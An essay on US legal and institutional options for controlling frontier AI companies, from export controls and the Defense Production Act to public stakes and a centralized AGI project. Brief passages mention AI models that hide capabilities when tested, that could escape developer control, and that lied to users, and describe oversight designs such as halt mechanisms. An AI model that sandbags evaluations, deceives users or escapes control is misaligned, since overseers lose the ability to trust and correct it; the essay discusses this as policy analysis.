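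Forethought argues for having several companies partly because rivals can expose each other's malpractice. In this dispute, rivalry weakened a safeguard, because a company that insisted on limits risked losing the work to one that didn't. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers kept selling to the Pentagon. If all the suppliers had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to compel the companies.

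A company has more leverage when it sells a model nobody else can supply, but only until a competitor offers a comparable one. On April 7, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced that it would make Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities, available for defensive security work. Ten days later, Amodei talked with senior White House officials about working together on it. Judge Lin cited news reports from around that time that the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos, even though the agency is part of the Pentagon.

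## Legal powers over AI companies, from contracts to public ownership

When a contract doesn't get the US government what it wants from an AI company, officials can use stronger measures. Roughly from weakest to strongest, these are security standards, export controls, secrecy orders, compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act, minority shareholdings, temporary control and full purchase. Under soft nationalization, officials adopt stronger measures step by step as new dangers alarm them, while the companies stay privately owned. The main reason to expect this instead of a takeover is that officials mostly want control over a few things, such as weapons, cyberattacks and sales to China. They can often get that control without taking on the company's payroll, debts and shareholder lawsuits.

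This ranking is only approximate. In June 2026 an export control, which sounds milder than a compulsory order, took two AI models away from every customer in the world within hours.

### Contracts and security standards

Contract conditions rest on the government's ordinary freedom to choose what it buys. They can cover how the government uses a model, how it tests new versions and what support it receives. But they bind only companies that want the government's business. Anthropic, for example, chose to lose the Pentagon's business.

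The government mostly applies security standards to companies through contracts. A standard clause requires defense contractors to protect sensitive information on their networks and report breaches, and classified work requires cleared staff and buildings. The Pentagon could write a stricter clause for model weights, but it would cover only the Pentagon's own suppliers. Outside these contracts, the government relies heavily on companies' promises. In September 2026 the leading companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and AI security, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Congress could make such standards compulsory for every company that trains very large models, without the government buying shares in any of them.

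### Export controls and secrecy orders

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

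Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around those safeguards. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

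The likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a license for sending sensitive technology abroad. The department's rules also cover "deemed exports," in which a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. An "is informed" letter lets the department impose a license requirement on one company immediately and privately. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor exports to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

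It is doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Someone who copies the weights clearly receives technology, but a customer who types a question receives only an answer, and the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of technology. The department has long classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The best argument for counting use as an export is that a rival can train its own model on millions of another model's answers and so acquire some of its abilities, a technique called distillation. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that it also doubted existing law was enough.

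The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, but the department withdrew the controls a week later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releasing future models, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. These commitments outlasted the order, whose legal basis was uncertain. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the White House's request. Altman accepted the case for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers."

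An export control can stop a company from supplying a model, but it can't make the company build one or hand it over. Secrecy orders are similarly limited and cover even less. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid a patent applicant to disclose an invention that would endanger national security, and the applicant can claim compensation. AI companies can avoid such orders by keeping their training methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents. Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, paid for it or otherwise controls it. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because federal law restricts information about their design even when a private person works it out alone. Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI before officials could classify a company's independent research.

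### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act goes further because it can force a company to act. Congress passed it for the Korean War, and three of its original seven titles remain. Title VII lets the government collect information, and President Biden used this power to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. Title III lets the government expand production through loans, guarantees and purchases. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion under the Act for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

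Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to fill defense orders before all others, so an AI company with overloaded servers would have to serve the Pentagon first. The president can also require a company to accept an order it doesn't want, and can allocate materials, services and facilities among users. Officials routinely issue priority orders, but the government has rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when it rationed aluminum and copper.

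Allocation would probably work better for chips than for models. Advanced chips are a physical product in short supply, as copper was in 1951, so an order sending a share of next year's output to a national project would resemble past uses of the law. Models raise harder questions. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), written during the Pentagon's dispute with the company, distinguishes two demands the government might make.

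The government might demand Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits on its use. It could argue that this is an existing product on different terms, because the weights would be the same. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Under the regulations, companies can generally reject orders for things they don't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

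Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. The FBI faced a similar problem when it tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it. An order to retrain might also violate the First Amendment if a court treated training choices as expression. Such an order would also be hard to enforce, because the Pentagon can measure steel plate when it arrives but would struggle to tell whether unwilling engineers had trained a model as well as they could.

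A threat to use the Defense Production Act may work even if the order would fail in court, since a company that defies the Act risks criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects a company to obey under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. The Act's breadth also worries people with no particular interest in AI. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilization into a way to subsidize favored industries.

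Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. Trump invoked the Act for oil production on October 22, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so an extension was presumably in force. The Act had lapsed for several weeks the previous autumn. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

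In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 and allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents declare national emergencies freely, so this condition may restrain them less than it seems. A draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also limit control over civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

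None of the surviving titles of the Defense Production Act lets the president take over a company. Title II of the original Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes.

### The steel seizure

In April 1952, with the Korean War under way and a steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, his commerce secretary, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The shareholders kept their shares, and the managers kept running the mills, now on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

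Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Commanding the armed forces did not entitle Truman to take over private industry to prevent a strike, and Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents this power in 1947.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought a president has the most power when Congress has authorized his action, an uncertain amount when Congress is silent, and the least when he acts against Congress's will. Congress has authorized priority orders for AI services that a company already sells. A presidential order seizing OpenAI would probably fall into Jackson's weakest category, because Congress once gave presidents a general power to requisition property and then let it lapse. An emergency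 alone would not make the order lawful, since Truman lost his case during a war.

One narrower power remains in the Selective Service Act, which lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces. Congress designed it for factories that make articles and materials, and no court has decided whether it covers a data center or an AI model.

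The ruling restrains a president who acts alone, but Congress could authorize a takeover. In 2008 it let a regulator take control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, though no comparable law covers AI companies. The regulator replaced both chief executives within days of using that power and left private shareholders in place. This arrangement, called conservatorship, was meant to be temporary, but the regulator was still in charge more than 15 years later.

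### Just compensation and the price

Even with authority from Congress, the government must pay "just compensation" under the Fifth Amendment when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually define this as the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The government must also pay for temporary takings. After it seized coal mines during the Second World War, the Supreme Court made it cover losses that its operation of one mine had caused the owner. Trade secrets can also count as property, so the government could not simply copy a company's weights for free. The payment would be hard to calculate, because the company would keep its own copy but face a new competitor.

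The government usually doesn't have to compensate a company for a regulation that only lowers its value. This gives officials a strong reason to regulate AI companies rather than take ownership of them.

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it discussed a government stake, and CoinGape reports that it has since sought funding at a $1.4 trillion valuation. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic could each go public at a valuation of around $1 trillion. The table uses that figure for Anthropic, although the company's actual valuation could differ considerably.

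| Company and valuation | 5 percent | 51 percent | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at $852 billion | $43 billion | $435 billion | $852 billion |
| OpenAI at $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $714 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| Anthropic at $1 trillion | $50 billion | $510 billion | $1 trillion |

The United States budgeted roughly $1 trillion for national defense in fiscal year 2026. At the higher OpenAI valuation, a 5 percent stake in both companies would cost about 12 percent of that budget, a 51 percent stake would cost more than all of it, and buying both outright would cost nearly two and a half times the budget. The government would pay only once and could later sell the shares, but buyers who want control generally pay more than the market price. The totals also exclude future training runs, data centers that other firms own, and any part of Google or Meta. By comparison, in 2009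 the government paid about $50 billion for 61 percent of General Motors, which was bankrupt.

### Shares without control

OpenAI has offered to give the government shares for free. Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Altman first raised the idea with Trump in 2025. In April 2026 the company proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI, and it later discussed a figure of 5 percent. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that Altman wanted every American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. The fund would probably need an act of Congress. Executives at Microsoft and Meta have been unenthusiastic, and Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration as of July, according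 to CoinGape.

Trump endorsed the general idea on June 5, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government-backed savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. When TIME later asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger public stake, 50 percent of the large AI companies.

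The model for Trump's idea is his 2025 deal with the chipmaker Intel. The government received about 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. (Some reports give $11.1 billion, including $2.2 billion in earlier grants.) The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Taxpayers can profit from selling the shares if Intel does well, but the shares give officials almost no way to stop a management decision they dislike.

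Company shares can carry both a claim on the company's value, through dividends or a later sale, and a vote. Shareholders use their votes mainly to choose directors, who appoint the managers. A government with 5 percent of the shares and full voting rights could still be outvoted every time, and nonvoting shares would give it only the financial claim.

A government that bought 51 percent of the ordinary shares in a leading AI company might still not control it. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in 2025, its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. To choose who runs either company, the government would also have to change these rules.

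A government can also control a company without owning it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the U.S. government obtained a "golden share" that lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions, though it holds no ordinary equity. A similar share in an AI company could let officials block a sale to foreigners or a transfer of the weights abroad, but a veto would not let them order a training run.

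Public shareholding also creates a conflict of interest. If the government had owned 5 percent of OpenAI in June, it could have profited from its own order against Anthropic. Even if officials had acted solely on security grounds, Anthropic would have had good reason to doubt it. Semafor reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, called the proposal for government stakes a "head-scratcher."

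### The argument over public ownership

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) would nationalize the companies only if they fail. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues that investors may decide the business can't be profitable, because models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, while competitors, including Chinese ones, give away models that are only slightly worse. Yet many people depend on the companies' products, and their staff have rare skills. Schneier and Sanders would therefore turn a collapsed company's research into national laboratories under congressional oversight and run its computing like a public utility. They would not rescue investors, and would bring staff pay into line with the civil service.

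Waiting for a company to fail would solve much of the price problem, because shares in a bankrupt company are worth little. But a public laboratory would still depend on the firms that own the data centers. Investors also show few signs of rejecting OpenAI, which was seeking a higher valuation within weeks of the article. And the plan would not satisfy most advocates of a national AI project, because Schneier and Sanders want the laboratories to make AI useful and give up the pursuit of AGI, which they consider fanciful and antisocial.

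Sacks ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the country had at least five major AI companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. This argument is persuasive if a single company fails. It is weaker if investors abandon the whole business at once, because the survivors would probably be companies such as Google and Meta, which can pay for AI with advertising revenue. Schneier and Sanders would consider that bad for the public, though Sacks could reasonably call it competition.

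Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to public ownership in any form. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls equity stakes "soft" nationalization and outright ownership "hard," using "soft" more broadly than is usual. He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that a government with shares in AI companies would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

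His alternative is a good answer to the case for minority stakes. The federal corporate tax already takes 21 percent of a company's taxable profits, more than a 5 percent shareholder could claim, and it doesn't give officials a reason to favor one company over another. But a tax doesn't address the concerns of people who want public ownership because they think private firms can't keep model weights from Chinese spies or shouldn't control such powerful systems. Rules might address those concerns, but the June order is a reason to be wary of relying on them. Although the government owned no part of Anthropic, it used a law that Congress did not write for that purpose to decide which customers could have the company's models.

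Supporters of a takeover have to explain how the government would keep the staff. It can buy the shares, the weights and the remaining leases, but the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on forced labor prevents it from making the researchers stay. Schneier and Sanders accept that people unhappy with civil service pay will leave for any private laboratories that still pay more. In a collapse, there might be few such jobs. But if the government nationalized one successful company while its competitors kept hiring, many of the people who know how to build the next model could leave within weeks.

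## How a single government-run project would be organized

The Army got most of the Manhattan Project's scientists and engineers by contracting with the companies and universities that employed them, rather than by buying those institutions. People who want a national AI effort often cite the project. *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from SCSP, a think tank founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for "moonshot" programs modeled on it. Private institutions did most of the Manhattan Project's work, though the comparison tends to bring to mind a state laboratory full of government scientists.

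### An Army project staffed by contractors

A civilian research office under the engineer Vannevar Bush began work on the atomic bomb through contracts. In 1941 it hired Columbia University to study gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, according to K-25 History Center's *The Manhattan Project*. Late that year Bush suggested that the Army take over once full-scale construction began, according to the official 1945 history, Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. In 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District, and General Leslie Groves took command that September.

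Groves controlled the money, the sites and the security. He left the physics to scientific directors such as J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos. The Army first planned to make the Los Alamos scientists officers, but several physicists objected, and the scientists instead worked for the University of California, which held the contract to run the laboratory.

The government directed the Manhattan Project, but contractors employed most of the workers. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Union Carbide operated the gaseous diffusion plant, and a Kodak subsidiary operated another that separated uranium with magnets. A map in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* shows several hundred government, university and industrial sites.

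In December 1942 nobody knew which method would produce enough material for a bomb. One committee compared the options and a second reviewed its findings. Groves drafted the recommendation, and Bush sent it to President Roosevelt, who approved it on December 28, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Groves could then build full-scale gaseous diffusion and plutonium plants at the same time. Funding several methods at once protected the project from a bad guess, though it looked wasteful. In 1944 Los Alamos found that its simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium, so it reorganized to develop a harder one while the uranium bomb went ahead with the simple design.

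Most members of Congress voted to fund the Manhattan Project without knowing what the money would buy. Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, wrote in a memo that the funds came from the Corps of Engineers and from an account called "Expediting Production." He and General George Marshall had testified about the project off the record, and officials had described it to a House appropriations subcommittee only in general terms. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* says Congress authorized $800 million in 1944. When Senator Harry Truman asked about the spending, Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop his investigation, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Aftergood (2014) considers these methods the template for secret programs during and after the Cold War, so the government could draw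 on long experience if it wanted to hide the funding of an AI project.

Aschenbrenner thinks an AI project shouldn't repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials. He overstates that secrecy a little when he writes that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project. A few congressional leaders did, and so did Henry Wallace, the vice president before Truman.

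### Bringing in the AI companies

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* forecasts a project that would give contractors an even larger role. Private firms make parts for American nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished weapon, whereas the AI companies would be partners in the venture that builds the finished system. For this reason, he calls the project "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction.

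He expects officials to act once most leading scientists agree that AGI is close and something frightening happens, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure by itself. He would prefer them to start a couple of years earlier, because it takes time to secure the laboratories, educate officials and turn several rival companies into one working organization. He doesn't specify how much pressure the companies would be under to merge "voluntarily". In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes one way the government might apply pressure, which is to use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing capacity that nobody outside the project could train a leading model. The companies would keep their shares but lose their main business. She notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act's powers extend that far.

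Aschenbrenner trusts the existing constitutional system, including courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, more than any company's board to command the project. He names no agency to run it and admits that hardly anyone has worked out how to organize it.

*America's Superintelligence Project* was published in April 2025 by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, who interviewed more than 100 specialists. If one department oversees the project, the Harrises think it will probably have to be the Energy Department, which knows supercomputers, power supply and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such fast-moving work day to day. The department would therefore supervise the project, closely watching security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command, while the AI companies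 did the building. One option is for the department to sponsor a consortium of federally funded research centers, which outside organizations run for the government, an arrangement still used at Los Alamos.

### A lead over China, and who pays for it

The Harrises want the project to build and keep a substantial US lead over China. They argue that a lead would help against whichever danger one fears most, because it would keep a decisive weapon from a rival, give researchers more time to learn to control the systems, and stop Xi Jinping from holding power that no court or legislature could check. The project would pursue the lead by delaying China's progress, protecting American research from theft, and only then advancing the technology. The order matters to them because they believe China can steal whatever the companies discover, so faster American research would help China at least as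 much.

The Harrises would have private investors pay for the models, since they already fund the industry and expect a return. Investors would receive the profits from any model the project could sell safely, perhaps in proportion to each company's value at the time of a merger. The Harrises concede that this could give the largest companies too much influence over the rules. The government would pay for security, research on controlling the systems, and oversight, which earn investors little. The Harrises want Congress to provide "no-year" money, which an agency can keep until it spends it. That would protect the project from the temporary funding laws that have held back the Genesis Mission, but Congress would lose its annual chance to reconsider the funding.

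The plan also joins the project to an offensive counterintelligence team, which would look for spies and disrupt rival AI projects abroad. The team would use the models' new abilities against adversaries as they emerged, and what it learned would influence what the project built next. Redactions hide most of the details. The Harrises accept that these operations could provoke retaliation, but argue that building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would provoke it anyway. That argument is reasonable for the project as a whole but less convincing for any particular operation, since a rival may tolerate a distant threat longer than an attack on its data centers.

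Hastings-Woodhouse would keep intelligence and development strictly separate. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that exaggerated estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. The people running an AI project would have a similar motive to exaggerate China's progress, because a closer race justifies more money and fewer delays. This is a serious problem for the Harrises' design, in which the people who report on the race would work closely with the people running the project.

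### A project that can stop itself

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralized government AI project less dangerous if it happens, without taking a position on whether it should. Her paper announces four priorities but sets out only three: leaders should keep assessing how hard it is to align the systems (make them reliably do what people intend), stay free to abandon the race if they can't do this safely, and plan from the start for what the country will do with AGI once it exists.

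Her first safety feature is a set of channels for reporting bad news. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. Urgent warnings would travel on a system like CRITIC, which the government set up in 1959 for intelligence about imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take their case to an expert panel outside their chain of command, and someone else could present it if they wanted to stay anonymous.

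The second feature lets any technical employee halt a training run, much as a Toyota worker can stop the production line. The employee would contact a designated colleague who never interacts with the model and so can't be persuaded by it. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt. A spy could abuse the employees' power to sabotage the work, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the damage would be limited because senior people would have to approve the halt within about an hour.

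Congress would give a board of civilian technical experts legal authority to approve or block large training runs and new uses of a model inside the project. The board would most closely resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose decisions bind the nuclear industry. To be able to say no to a president, though, the board needs members whom the president can't easily remove. President Trump dismissed one of the commission's members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and Hanson said he had received no cause.

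Two smaller teams inside the project would check its work. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one Congress created for Afghanistan's reconstruction, would test whether the safety methods worked. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage but would not decide how to respond, so that hopes for the project would be less likely to bias its estimates.

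The project would have a geopolitics division to track China's progress and plan for emergencies, including theft of the weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power. A verification project, perhaps at Sandia National Laboratories, would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, such as chips that refuse forbidden computations. It could work with foreign scientists because it would not need access to the secret models. The project would also have a plan for using AI to do AI research. The plan would set a hard limit on how much the models may speed up the work, because people might have to do 30 times as much checking if research became 30 times faster.

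This is the most developed of the three designs, but it depends on science that doesn't exist. Before each major step, the technical teams would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause. A government that created the project to beat China would find a pause hard to accept.

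### One training run, from proposal to use

None of the three AI proposals gives one office the job of deciding what to build next, such as a model trained with ten times the computing power of the last one. In 1942, Groves drafted the Manhattan Project's equivalent of a request to build such a model. The Harrises want the AI project to favor narrow tools that help against China until researchers know how to control a broader system, but engineers who have spent their careers on general-purpose models may want something else.

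Under the Harrises' plan, investors would pay for the training run, and public money would cover its security and safety work. Investors would earn a return only if the project could sell the model. The Harrises don't say who would bear the loss if the board blocked the run or officials decided the model was too dangerous to sell, and investors would surely want to know that before committing money.

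The board would then vote on the safety case, and Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority for training to start. The board would vote again after pre-training, the first phase of training, and before engineers adjusted the model's behavior. It would vote a third time before anyone in the project used the model. Evaluators would test the model, auditors would check the tests, and the risk team would estimate the danger of the next step. The board would have the final say on resuming after a pause, but Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't explain what would happen if the president ordered the engineers to continue anyway.

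The largest gap in these proposals is who would make strategic decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves them to the "wider policy establishment" rather than the board, to limit the board's power. Aschenbrenner wants a "sane chain of command" but doesn't describe one. The Harrises mostly list questions, including how many people must approve a major decision and how to remove a leader whom an adversary has compromised.

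Few people would want to copy how the Manhattan Project decided to use the bomb. A committee advised the president, and four physicists advised the committee but had no vote. Other scientists petitioned against using the bomb on Japan, with no effect. The operators of a nuclear weapon have few choices, mainly where to aim and whether to launch. But as the Harrises point out, a person can give an AI model almost any instruction, so approving the model does little to determine how it will be used. Officials would have to decide which instructions need a second signature before the model was ready.

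### Buying results from several companies

The government could also leave the companies separate and pay for what they deliver. Operation Warp Speed, which the Trump administration launched in May 2020, did this for Covid vaccines. Like the Manhattan Project, it paired a general, Gustave Perna, with a scientific leader, the former drug executive Moncef Slaoui. It also followed the Manhattan Project in backing several technical routes at once, choosing six vaccine candidates, two from each of three technologies. The government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators cleared its vaccine, and helped Moderna pay for development. Factories made doses before the trials ended, so that a successful vaccine could ship immediately. Regulators authorized the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, but two of the six candidates never reached American patients.

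Part of the inspiration was an advance market commitment, in which buyers promise to pay for a product before anyone has made it. Statecraft credits an earlier commitment, for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries, with helping to produce three vaccines and immunize more than 150 million children. For AI, the government could publish a specification and pay any company whose model met it, without merging the companies.

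The first difficulty is writing the specification. Regulators told vaccine makers in advance that a Covid vaccine should be at least 50 percent effective, and trials with tens of thousands of volunteers could measure that. AGI has no agreed test, and a company that stood to earn billions from a benchmark would train its model to score well on it. Safety is even harder to specify, because a model may recognize that it is being tested and hide what it can do.

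Payment on delivery also comes too late to prevent some of the dangers. A failed vaccine trial mostly harms the company's finances, but an insider could misuse a powerful AI model, or the model could escape its developers' control, before the company had delivered anything. The government would therefore need rights to inspect the work and stop it, so it would again be supervising the company as well as buying from it. Pfizer gave up each dose it sold, but an AI company can sell the government a copy of a model and keep using the original. The companies that lost the competition might also own models nearly as capable.

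Warp Speed gave companies a reason to take risks they might otherwise have avoided. AI companies already spend enormous sums in the hope of winning commercial customers, so a government promise to buy their models would change less. Such a promise could do more for equipment that the market neglects. *America's Superintelligence Project* suggests government purchase guarantees for a secure version of the small controller chips that monitor servers even when the servers are off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of these chips, and an attacker who controlled them could get deep into a data center. Engineers can write a specification for such a chip and test whether a supplier has met it.

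## One merged American project or several competing companies

Operation Warp Speed kept its vaccine makers in competition, but Aschenbrenner expects the AI companies to combine. In a Forethought research note they call rough, published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compared centralizing AGI development with keeping several projects. They define centralization as either merging all Western AGI projects, by which they mostly mean American ones, or shutting down all but the leader.

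They are very unsure whether centralization would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. The strongest argument for a merger seems to be that it would end racing between the companies.

### Racing between American companies

A company that slows down for safety risks falling behind its rivals. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. It later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A single project would have no American rival to fall behind, although teams inside it might still race each other.

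A merger would also remove the pressure to look safer than the competition. Rivals have reason to expose each other's malpractice, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. Davidson and Hadshar call this a race to the top, and don't claim to know whether it outweighs the race to the bottom.

The evidence so far that competition encourages safety is mixed. In a debate with Davidson in the comments on the forum version of Davidson and Hadshar's article, a critic pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, himself included, switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this counted against relying on consumers. In September 2026, though, Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level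 access to AI companies, and Altman backed the idea within days. Competition can evidently lead companies to make safety promises, but it is less clear that it leads them to do safety work that reduces their sales.

Regulation might remove much of the racing between companies without merging them. One option in the Forethought analysis is to require a central body's approval before any company trains a significantly more capable model. The critic replied that rules this strict amount to centralization. Davidson answered that several companies under a strict regulator still differ from one project with sole control of the technology, and the difference matters if the main fear is concentrated power.

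No such regulator exists. In November 2026, Tam reported in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, tests before release or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law. California makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. These state rules may make companies more careful, but they don't stop one company from training a model sooner because another is about to. Davidson and Hadshar list weak regulation among the main reasons their guess could be wrong.

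Having more companies could be more dangerous even if they don't race. The critic compared each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. If every project had an independent 5 percent chance of building a system that escapes human control, one project would carry a 5 percent risk and five would carry about 23 percent. Davidson replied that more projects also mean more chances to solve the problem, and that one responsible company could share its solution or use its safe AI to check everyone else's. Who is right depends on whether one project's success can offset another's failure. Davidson thinks it can for the next few years, but might not once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. He later wrote that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

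### How much time pooling would buy

Davidson and Hadshar argue that a merger might also ease the race with China. If the American companies combined their chips, they would move faster and increase the US lead, which could allow a pause at the most dangerous point, between human-level AI and superintelligence.

Suppose each leading project's compute grows by a factor of g every year, and k equal projects pool their compute. The merged project immediately has k times as much compute as each had before. A single project would have needed t years to reach that level by itself, where g^t = k, so merging saves 12 × ln(k) / ln(g) months of compute growth.

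With three projects and fivefold annual growth, the gain is 12 × 1.10 / 1.61, or about 8 months. Other assumptions change it considerably:

| Equal projects merged | Compute grows threefold a year | Compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 months | 5.2 months |
| 3 | 12.0 months | 8.2 months |
| 5 | 17.6 months | 12.0 months |

The country gets this gain only once. Afterwards the merged project has to buy chips and build data centers like anyone else.

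Real projects have unequal shares of compute, and a leader that already has 60 percent would gain only about 4 months from a merger. The formula also treats all compute as interchangeable, although companies use different chips and software, their data centers are far apart, and much of their capacity serves customers. A merged project could save more time than the formula implies by ending duplicate experiments and sharing trade secrets, but it could also lose ideas that only a rival would have pursued.

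The most important omission is that competition probably drives some of the growth in compute. If three companies merged and growth fell from fivefold to threefold a year, then after just over two years the merged project would have less compute than a single company would have had without the merger.

A merger would take time. Boeing and Lockheed Martin announced a merger of their rocket-launch businesses in May 2005 and completed it 19 months later, in December 2006. Reorganizing the factories took even longer. AI companies could keep training models while their lawyers negotiated, so a slow merger would mostly delay the 8-month gain. But there would be no gain if AGI arrived before the merger closed, or if the reorganization disrupted research for eight months. An emergency law could speed up the paperwork, but it couldn't make three groups of engineers adopt one system any faster.

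### China's answer

Suppose the United States is 6 months ahead, and pooling increases the lead to 14 months. The Chinese government could merge its own companies in response. If it combined three equal projects with the same fivefold growth, it would also gain 8 months. The lead would return to 6 months, and both countries would reach AGI sooner, with less time to prepare.

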